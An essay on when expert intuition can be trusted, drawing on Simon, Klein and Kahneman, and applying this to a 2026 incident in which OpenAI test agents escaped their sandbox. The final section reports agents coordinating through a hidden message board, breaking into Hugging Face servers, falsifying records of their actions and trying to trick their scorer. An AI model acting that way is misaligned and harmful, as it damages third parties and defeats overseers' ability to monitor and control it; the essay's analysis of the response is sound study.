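# Whether expert intuition can be trusted in unprecedented AI crises

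## What is expert intuition, and what makes an AI crisis unprecedented?

Expert intuition is a judgment that comes to an experienced person quickly, without conscious reasoning. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first say how they knew. Research on such judgments began with chess players in the 1940s and later spread to firefighters, naval officers and nuclear plant controllers.

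If an advanced AI system does something dangerous, the people who build and oversee it may have only hours or days to decide how to respond. Whether their intuition is trustworthy depends on where intuition comes from and how closely the situation resembles anything they have faced before.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), traced intuition to memory. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to stored information, which holds the answer. Intuition, in Simon's words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He compared it to recognizing a friend's face, which we do at once even though we could not describe the features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. A good cook does the same kind of thing when judging, without a rule, how long a dish should stay in the oven.

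Simon described an expert's knowledge as a very large set of if-then pairs that works like an indexed encyclopedia. A doctor notices symptoms, the symptoms bring a diagnosis to mind, and the diagnosis brings a treatment. On this account, intuition isn't mystical, but it can't help with a situation that matches none of the pairs the expert has learned.

The evidence came first from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found that masters thought of good moves sooner but did not consider more moves. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces in the right place,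 the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but that each item for a chess master is a familiar group of four or five pieces, so the master's advantage is not simply a better memory. According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, learned over about ten years of serious play.

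Three players are too few to establish a general law, and later evidence showed that the result was slightly overstated. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. A player rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from a real position, but only about one more from a random board. Gobet and Simon attributed this small advantage mainly to chance, since someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them even in a scrambled position. Experts therefore lose most of their advantage when the material is unfamiliar, but keep a little of it.

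Chess masters seem to rely heavily on recognition to choose moves as well as to remember positions. Simon pointed to masters who play many opponents at once. They move quickly and hardly calculate ahead, but play only a little worse than in a tournament.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein extended the question from chess to firefighting. In 1985, in work for the US Army, he and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. Each commander told the story from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and stopped at every point where the commander could have acted differently, finding 156 such points in 32 incidents. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gives the full account of the study, which was first published in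 1986.

The researchers had expected that commanders, with no time to weigh a full list of options, would compare just two. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but commanders compared options at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points. At 127 of the 156 points, they recognised a familiar type of situation and responded as they normally would to that type, usually in under a minute. Many denied having decided anything. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalled a firefighter who described taking his hoses into a burning house but insisted he had made no decision. When Klein asked why he had not worked from outside, the firefighter replied that this would have driven the fire deeper into the house and that he had never seen it as a choice.

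The study has weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It relied on commanders' memories, sometimes years after the fire. The interviewers often had to supply the alternative option by asking what a novice might have done, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. Most importantly, the study examined how commanders decided, not whether they decided well, so the interviews are good evidence that experienced people work by recognition but much weaker evidence of how often recognition is right.

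Klein and his colleagues used the interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a type of situation, thinks of one workable action, and tests it by imagining it carried out.

In December 1981 a captain answered a call about a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from the street, went down a side stairwell and found the clothes chute in flames. He knew this type of fire. When a building channels flames upwards, firefighters try to get above them. In the model, recognising the type brings to mind at once which signs matter, what will probably happen next, which goals are realistic and what to do. The captain assumed that the fire was only minutes old and that his crew could contain it, so he wanted a hose on the second floor and did not think of evacuating the building.

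The captain could then check his recognition against what he expected to happen. Crews reported that the fire had passed the first floor, then the second, then the third. Walking round to the front, he saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. This no longer fitted a small fire in a chute. He pictured how the fire must have climbed to the top of the building and spread along the corridor towards the front, and he recognised a different situation, in which the residents were in danger. This changed his goal and his actions. He called for more crews, sent firefighters to search the fourth floor and had them protect the front staircase. About twenty people got out. The captain's first reading was wrong, but he could see that within minutes from conditions in the building.

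A rescue from the same set of interviews better illustrates how experts test an action by imagining it. A woman lay semi-conscious and face down across the metal supports of a highway sign, above the road. The lieutenant in charge first imagined fitting the standard harness and saw that his crew would have to turn her over, which was dangerous, so he rejected it. A second standard device had the same fault, and he could not think of a simple enough way around it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to fasten themselves to ladders. His crew could attach it from behind, and he ordered them to use it. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

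The ladder belt was made to go round a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slid through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope round her wrists would have worked, but the lieutenant thought of that only afterwards. He had imagined the standard harness accurately because he knew how people use it, but he had never seen a ladder belt used this way and didn't foresee that it would be too big for her.

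Klein's work belongs to naturalistic decision making, a research tradition that studies how experts decide in the field and tends to admire their skill. Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies the predictable errors of intuitive judgment and tends to distrust it. That second tradition grew out of a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas almost always predicted people's behaviour better than clinicians did. Both traditions distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and nearly effortless, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes attention. The recognition-primed decision model uses both, since an action comes to mind quickly and the expert then tests it slowly in imagination. When Kahneman and Klein compared their views, they agreed that intuition should be trusted only when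 the environment is regular and the expert has had a proper chance to learn it.

### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is a situation caused by or centred on an AI system in which someone must make a high-stakes decision within hours or days. A developer may have to halt a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model, because the unfinished model is behaving strangely. It may have to delay a release that customers and investors expect. If the system is already in use, someone may have to decide whether to cut off access, and for whom. Someone must also decide whether to warn others, such as rival developers or a government, who may have the same problem without knowing it, and eventually whether to tell the public.

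A mistake in either direction does harm. Halting a run over a false alarm wastes money and time, while letting it continue may produce something dangerous. Publicly disclosing a weakness before it is repaired can alert attackers, but staying silent leaves other people exposed.

Hours or days are much longer than a fire allows, so the people in charge of an AI crisis can usually call a meeting, which the captain at the clothes chute could not. But they may have no earlier case to discuss.

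### Three degrees of novelty

Every crisis is new in some respect, so it helps to separate three degrees of novelty.

The lowest is a new instance of a known type. The captain had never fought a fire in that building, but he had seen similar buildings and fires. An AI developer that closes a customer's account for using its chatbot to write fraudulent emails is in much the same position if it has closed many such accounts before.

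The next degree is a new combination of known parts. One of Klein's commanders faced a burning chemical plant with storage tanks close by. Foam works best on a chemical fire and water works best for cooling tanks, but water dilutes foam and ruins it. He cooled the tanks first and switched to foam only when he judged from the steam and heat waves that they were safe. Knowing the parts was enough there because he also understood how they affected each other, but it is not always enough. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The crews had had no opportunity to learn how such a fire behaves. If an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, broke into a company's computers, that would also combine known parts. Security staff understand break-ins and AI researchers understand agents, but far fewer people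 have dealt with the two together.

The third and highest degree is a new type of crisis, whose causes nobody has learned. For example, a model's behaviour might change abruptly during training in a way that neither experience with earlier models nor any existing theory could explain. Engineers could stop the run, but they could not predict from experience what would happen if they restarted it.

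A situation is unprecedented when no earlier case is similar enough for its outcome to guide the decision. This is always true of a new type of crisis, and it is true of a new combination of familiar parts if they affect each other in ways nobody has seen.

The incident in the fireground study that came closest to being a new type was a fire at an oil pumping station in December 1983. A tank ruptured and the oil ignited, with flames more than 50 feet high, a fierce wind and no water supply on the site. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of their chiefs had seen anything like it. One said, "our heads were like stone." Commanders had relied on recognition at 117 of 134 decision points in the other incidents, but the chiefs did so at only 10 of 22 in this one. They conferred repeatedly, spent two days on attempts that failed, and stopped on the third day to plan. They had time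 to deliberate, but they did not know enough about such fires to predict what any of their options would do.

Outside help ended the fire after a week. A team from an oil company first came as experts, boasted of their courage and climbed the burning tank, but had to retreat when the equipment failed. Two specialists from another firm then looked over the site and knew what to do, what equipment to order and where to get it. Klein and colleagues attributed the eventual success largely to consultants who had experience of fires that size. The fire was unprecedented for the chiefs but familiar to these consultants, so whether a crisis is of a new type depends on what everyone within reach has learned, not only on the experience of the person in charge.

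*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), written for ShadowBox Training, a firm that teaches the skills behind Klein's model, sets the pumping station aside as "far from a typical case". That is reasonable when training people to fight ordinary fires, but the pumping station is the study's most relevant case for an unprecedented AI crisis.

Recognition depends on experience of earlier cases, and nobody has that experience in a new type of crisis, including any consultant the people in charge might call. Klein reviewed 25 decisions that had been labelled poor and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Experts may still recognise fragments, as chess masters do on a scrambled board. An answer may also come to mind quickly and feel right, because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people have intuitions even about matters in which they have no skill.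 It is unclear how far such an answer can be trusted when it isn't based on any earlier case.

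## When does experience produce intuition that can be trusted?

Kahneman and Klein came to this question with opposite experiences of intuition. While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. Klein had started by studying fire commanders, whose quick decisions mostly seemed to turn out well.

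Kahneman proposed that he and Klein write together. He disliked what he called "angry science", in which rivals try to embarrass each other in print, and wanted people who disagree to look for the answer together. Klein recalls in *Conversations With Kahneman* that they began in 2004, worked together for about six years, and soon gave up trying to convert each other. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalled that colleagues on both sides objected to the project.

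The two compared cases in which intuition had worked with cases in which it had failed and asked what separated them. They ran no experiments together, so their conclusions are a synthesis of earlier research. They acknowledged that others, including the psychologists James Shanteau and Robin Hogarth, had anticipated many of these conclusions.

### The two conditions

If intuition is recognition, as Simon argued, it can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must contain signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

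Kahneman and Klein call the reliability of the signs the validity of the environment. An expert need not be able to name the signs, but they must exist. Researchers identified the signs the neonatal nurses relied on by questioning them about particular infants. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training course. Fire commanders also work in a fairly regular environment, since a building very probably shows some sign before it collapses.

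Stock pickers have no reliable signs of a coming price rise to learn, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the same analyst may still be good at valuing the company. Earnings, growth and competition are useful guides to what a share is worth, and analysts tend to agree on that value. Changes in the price around it are close to random.

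The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' forecasts of political and economic events. The experts were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such long-term forecasting is impossible, because large historical developments depend on too many accidents. They give the example of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If those had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

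If an environment has no valid signs, practice can't improve intuition. A person may guess several coin flips correctly, but there is nothing to learn from them. If valid signs exist but the person has had no chance to learn them, a correct intuition can only be luck.

Tetlock's result does not show on its own which condition failed. Political forecasters wait years to learn whether they were right, and the answer is often open to argument, so poor feedback could have kept them from learning whatever predictive signs existed. The reasoning also becomes circular if experts' failure is the evidence that an environment lacks validity, because low validity then can't explain the failure. Researchers need to measure how predictable a task is without looking at how well experts do it.

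An environment can be uncertain and still be valid. Good poker players lose many hands, but some bets reliably improve the chance of winning, and players get better at finding them with practice. Weather forecasting is similar. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained 90 percent of the time when meteorologists had forecast a 90 percent chance of rain. The meteorologists could not be sure about any particular day, but the signs they used had a stable relationship to the weather. A single result is weak feedback in such environments. A good bet can lose and a bad one can win, so a poker player has to learn from many hands.

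### Measuring predictability

Psychologists use the lens model to separate the predictability of a task from the skill of the person doing it. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace it to Egon Brunswik and Fritz Heider, who studied perception in the 1920s and 1930s. People can't observe tomorrow's weather or a patient's disease directly, so they judge it through cues, such as today's air pressure or a rash, as if through a lens. The model describes how the cues relate to both the truth and the person's judgment.

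In 1955 Kenneth Hammond used the model to study ten clinical psychologists, who estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to inkblots. He then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The typical correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The lens model equation breaks such a correlation into parts:

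r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between a person's judgments and the true outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the true outcomes and the best predictions that a weighted sum of the cues can give.
- Rs is the person's consistency, the correlation between the person's actual judgments and a weighted sum of the cues fitted to those judgments.
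- G is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the person makes good use of something the sums miss, such as a cue that the researchers did not record or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose an expert weighs the cues well and applies them consistently, so that G and Rs are both 0.9, and that C is zero. In a predictable environment, where Re is 0.9, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. If Re falls to 0.2, accuracy falls to 0.16 with no loss of skill, and even perfect weighting and consistency would raise it only to 0.2.

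*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) applied the equation to 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55, and predictability, matching and consistency were each about 0.8. People matched the cues about equally well in predictable and unpredictable tasks, and overall they were about equally consistent. This supports Kahneman and Klein's view that poor accuracy may come from the environment rather than the person. The journal version (2008) found the same in a slightly different collection of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

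But matching explained more of the variation in accuracy across tasks (a correlation of 0.77) than predictability did (0.40). Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises and many were fairly predictable, so the collection includes few environments as unpredictable as stock picking.

A smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, covered 43 tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.42. The average ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a group of other professions.

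### Formulas and clinicians

Consistency helps explain why simple formulas so often beat clinicians in the studies that Meehl reviewed. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from the personality test results of 861 patients whether each was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' diagnoses were already known, so the answers could be checked. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but unlike the clinicians, they always gave the same answer for the same scores.

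Karelaia and Hogarth estimated this effect across their whole collection. Replacing each person with a formula that used that person's own weights would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

The broadest comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite is a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction, which means using a formula, was more accurate than clinicians in 63 studies, equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Formulas had a large advantage in predicting outcomes such as suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

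Kahneman and Klein take the formulas' better record mostly as evidence that the environment was hard to predict, not as proof that clinicians are incompetent. The formulas were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians, and the studies did not show clinicians missing strong signs that the formulas had picked up. People normally find strong, simple signs if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. When signs are weak, a formula detects them better and applies them consistently. But a formula can't help in a new type of crisis, because building one requires a body of similar cases.

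The comparison with formulas also shows that researchers disagree about what counts as an expert. Those in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking members of a profession whom they consider its best practitioners. Those in Kahneman's tradition ask whether a person does as well as the best use of the same information would allow. An experienced clinician who does better than a beginner but worse than a formula can therefore qualify as an expert under Klein's standard but not Kahneman's.

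### How many cases it takes to learn a sign

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, but Kahneman and Klein do not say how many cases are adequate. They cite an estimate that becoming a chess master takes 10,000 hours of practice, and note that a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less. The amount of practice needed depends largely on how strong the signs are.

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these authors, gives a rough idea. Suppose that an outcome has two equally likely results and that a certain sign points to the right one 70 percent of the time. An observer wants to tell this sign from a coin flip. The observer accepts a 5 percent risk of believing in a useless sign and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If p is the share of cases in which the sign is right, the number of cases required is approximately

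n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

A sign that is right 90 percent of the time takes about eight cases to learn, one that is right 70 percent of the time takes about 37, and one that is right 60 percent of the time takes about 150. A nurse who saw one relevant case a week could learn the 70 percent sign in nine months and the 60 percent sign in three years. Someone who saw one case a year would need most of a career to learn the 70 percent sign and could never learn the 60 percent sign.

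These figures are optimistic because they assume that the observer knows from the start which sign to watch, remembers every case and always finds out what happened. Someone who watches twenty signs at once will probably find one that, by chance, seems to work.

However, an individual does not have to experience all the cases personally. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students start with what earlier doctors learned from thousands of patients, and only then practise on their own. People likewise learned which mushrooms are poisonous from what happened to others who ate them. Pilots can practise rare emergencies in a simulator. All of this depends on somebody having seen enough cases to know what to teach.

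Teaching may matter more than the second condition suggests. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people became more accurate over an average of about 100 practice trials. They found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case helped, but information about how the signs were related to the outcome did help. They also found that experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate overall. These results count against the claim that valid signs and good feedback will eventually produce skill. They don't refute it, because 100 trials is little practice and, by the calculation above, too few to establish a weak sign. But they suggest that an expert who sees only how things turned out will learn slowly, and that knowing why helps a great deal.

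### When feedback misleads

Experience can also make intuition worse. Hogarth called an environment "wicked" when its feedback misleads people into learning the wrong lessons. The example Kahneman and Klein found most compelling is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of the patients did fall ill, because his examination had infected them.

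The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback, and his hunches matched what happened next. A statistician who looked only at the records would have judged him an excellent diagnostician. But he was infecting the patients himself, which he could have discovered only by leaving some of the suspected patients alone or by washing his hands.

In other wicked environments, people see only part of the evidence. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired turn out but never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who trusts graduates of famous universities may hire many good ones and take this as proof, although the people turned away might have been just as good. Similarly, shopkeepers know exactly how far they overestimated demand when goods are left over, but when they sell out, they know only that demand was higher than their stock. Over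 time they come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial reason to be accurate.

Larrick and Feiler use the word "wicked" for delayed and ambiguous feedback as well as misleading feedback. Delay and ambiguity mostly slow learning, but misleading feedback makes people more confident in a false belief the longer they work.

### Skill in one task and not in the next

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) looked for the features of a job that allow expertise to develop. He argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at stable subjects such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarise the professions that Shanteau placed on each side.

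| Evidence about the profession | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
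| Both, depending on the task | nurses, physicians, auditors |

The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback. Shanteau added that it helps if the thing being judged doesn't change, though this can't be essential, since test pilots and weather forecasters succeed in constantly changing conditions. Most of the unsuccessful professions try to predict human behavior, which depends on many causes an observer can't see.

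The professions on both lists show that a whole profession is too broad a category to trust or distrust. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that people have real skill in some tasks of their job and none in others, and the boundary is hard to see. Auditors may be good at checking money that customers owe but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein believe that nearly all professional expertise is fractionated.

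Klein and Kahneman reached the idea by thinking about different situations. Klein was thinking of people who do the same task for years and then meet an unfamiliar case, like a doctor with a patient whose symptoms fit no known disease. He was more hopeful than Kahneman that experts notice when a case is unfamiliar. Kahneman was thinking of people who apply knowledge that works well in one task to another. An intelligence analyst may know a foreign conflict in detail and often see short-term judgments about it confirmed. The same analyst's long-term forecasts may be worthless, but their failures come late and are easy to explain away, so the analyst's confidence in short-term judgments carries over to them.

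### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuitions do not feel different from unskilled ones, so people have no reliable way to tell whether an intuitive answer came from experience.

They illustrate this with a question about a student named Julie, who is about to graduate and could read fluently at the age of four. When people guess her average grade, most immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's grade. People have answered an easier question, about how precocious Julie was, without noticing that it was a different question.

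People's confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make them very certain. Larrick and Feiler note that when people say they are 90 percent sure of a prediction, they are typically right only about 70 percent of the time.

A few successes don't show that someone's intuition can be trusted either. In an unpredictable field, some people will do well by luck and naturally believe they have skill. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman argued that organisations tend to promote such people, because a leader who took reckless chances and won looks decisive. Klein agreed that senior executives are good at making others confident in their judgment even when there is little basis for it.

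Some experts know how confident to be. Weather forecasters are one example, and Larrick and Feiler add experienced bridge players. Both groups' confidence is informative because they meet the two conditions by working with reliable signs and getting quick, clear feedback. An outsider who doesn't know whether an expert meets these conditions can't tell from how confident the expert sounds. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people evaluating an intuition, including their own, to examine the environment and the expert's history of learning in it.

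### What remains in dispute

These conditions are widely accepted. Larrick and Feiler wrote of a "clear consensus" that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (2023) applies the two conditions to people who work with athletes. Even the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has criticised Kahneman's work for decades, holds a similar view. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026), he regards intuition as specific to a field and dependent on extensive training with feedback.

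Researchers agree on when intuition develops, but not on what it is. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, also from 2026, describes considerable controversy about the fundamental nature of expertise in decision-making. The conditions are also hard to apply to intermediate cases. Kahneman and Klein put medicine and firefighting near the high-validity end of the scale and stock picking at the low end, but they do not say how much validity is enough for intuition to be trusted.

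Klein and Kahneman disagreed about how far to trust intuition in environments with only some structure. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that major business decisions, such as entering a market or buying a company, are not made in high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was wary of intuition about anything the expert had not dealt with many times before, and he trusted it less than Klein did when a problem was unique or nearly so, as an unprecedented situation is in the extreme.

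Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about checklists. Klein wanted them for repetitive tasks in regular environments, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In a complex and ambiguous situation, a checklist may state what to do if a certain condition holds, but judging whether it holds takes expertise. Kahneman thought people need checklists most when validity is low, because checking where each number came from, or whether several reports share one source, can restrain overconfidence. These positions are more compatible than they sound, since Klein objected to lists that prescribe actions, while Kahneman recommended lists for checking how a group reached its view.

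Kahneman and Klein disagreed more deeply about when to use intuition. Kahneman advised decision makers to postpone it until they had gathered as much information as possible, because an early guess distorts how they interpret later evidence. Klein replied that methods for reducing error can also hinder insight, and that experts need a quick first reading to know which information is relevant. He said that people should always evaluate a gut feeling deliberately before acting on it. Kahneman also thought that people shouldn't simply obey one, except under time pressure, when they may have nothing else to follow.

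## Which judgments in an AI crisis rest on real experience?

Professional expertise is usually fractionated, meaning that people are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. "Trust the experts" is therefore too coarse a rule for an AI crisis, even when the experts are very good. In one night, the same team may have to decide which machines to disconnect, what an AI system was trying to do, whom to warn, and what a stronger system might do next. Its members may have decided which machines to disconnect hundreds of times without ever having had to judge what an AI system was trying to do.

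Such decisions can be examined one by one in an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators later published long accounts of the incident.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In the test, an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see the models' full abilities.

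Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI disclosed that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

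At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work by assigning one another tasks. By the end they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered this the first real-world case of losing control over an AI system, a danger researchers had long worried about.

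### The human decisions, by date

Most of what is known about the people involved comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, so they did not check who at the company knew what, or when.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes to communicate and agents reaching the internet without OpenAI's permission. The people who later led the incident response did not learn of the message board from these observations.

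On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and a way to move through the network. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

The agents' activity overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, saved its contents for study and revoked the agents' credentials. They then fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, deployed a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The leaders of the response still did not know that the message board existed.

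Just after midnight on July 8, the agents reached the internet again by a different route. They had a new message board by that afternoon. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on the 13th and announced the attack on July 16. Hugging Face also reported it to the police, without yet knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI's staff to an intrusion in their own systems. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI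 learned that it was the attacker. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

### Work the responders had practised

Much of the response was ordinary computer security. Security staff regularly revoke stolen credentials, isolate machines and rebuild servers, and the results are predictable. A revoked credential stops working whether a person or an AI agent holds it. Feedback is also quick. The rebuilt service went into use on July 6 and within hours had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

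OpenAI concluded that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make intruders faster and more thorough. Long-standing principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, still apply. Someone who has defended systems against intrusions for years meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions and can reasonably act on a quick judgment about one.

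However, this feedback is less complete than it seems. Responders learn at once whether they have closed a particular hole, but they learn about a hole they missed only if someone uses it and they notice. After the rebuild, with the old route closed and the evaluations running again, the agents had a new route within a day, and OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until July 19. During the clean-up, staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Responders' experience in closing holes therefore deserves more trust than their feeling that none are left.

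The decision to resume testing on July 7 depended on whether the known holes were closed and whether the agents would look for new ones and find them. The responders were well placed to judge the first question. On the second, security staff know that human intruders often come back, but they had no comparable experience for judging whether these agents would behave like intruders or like faulty software, which stops causing trouble once someone fixes it. Being right about the repair may have made people more confident about the agents, just as an intelligence analyst's short-term successes can make long-term forecasts feel sound.

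### Reading what the agents were doing

The team in late May and the on-call staff in June had seen programs leaving notes for one another. To judge how much this mattered, they had to know what the agents would do next, but they had no earlier case to learn from. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. The signs were also harder to interpret because the test, ExploitGym, requires agents to hack. Signs of hacking therefore had an innocent explanation, and people tend to stick with a familiar explanation once they have one.

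The later investigation gives some idea of how hard the agents were to understand. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could read the agents' raw reasoning and question OpenAI's researchers, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the records. The attack was already over, so they did not have to decide anything within hours.

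They still revised their account substantially after each return visit. At first they took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. After the second visit they realised that their roughly 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. They did not discover until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts.

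The investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Some of the published conclusions may therefore be wrong. But if three specialists with the full written reasoning needed several attempts to work out the aims of the agents under investigation, an on-call engineer with one alert had little chance of doing so at a glance.

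The published accounts still differ about those aims. OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports a different explanation from METR and Redwood. They said the agents could already produce the answer to any task before the attack, but expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. By this account, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

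METR's figures are consistent with both motives. An AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

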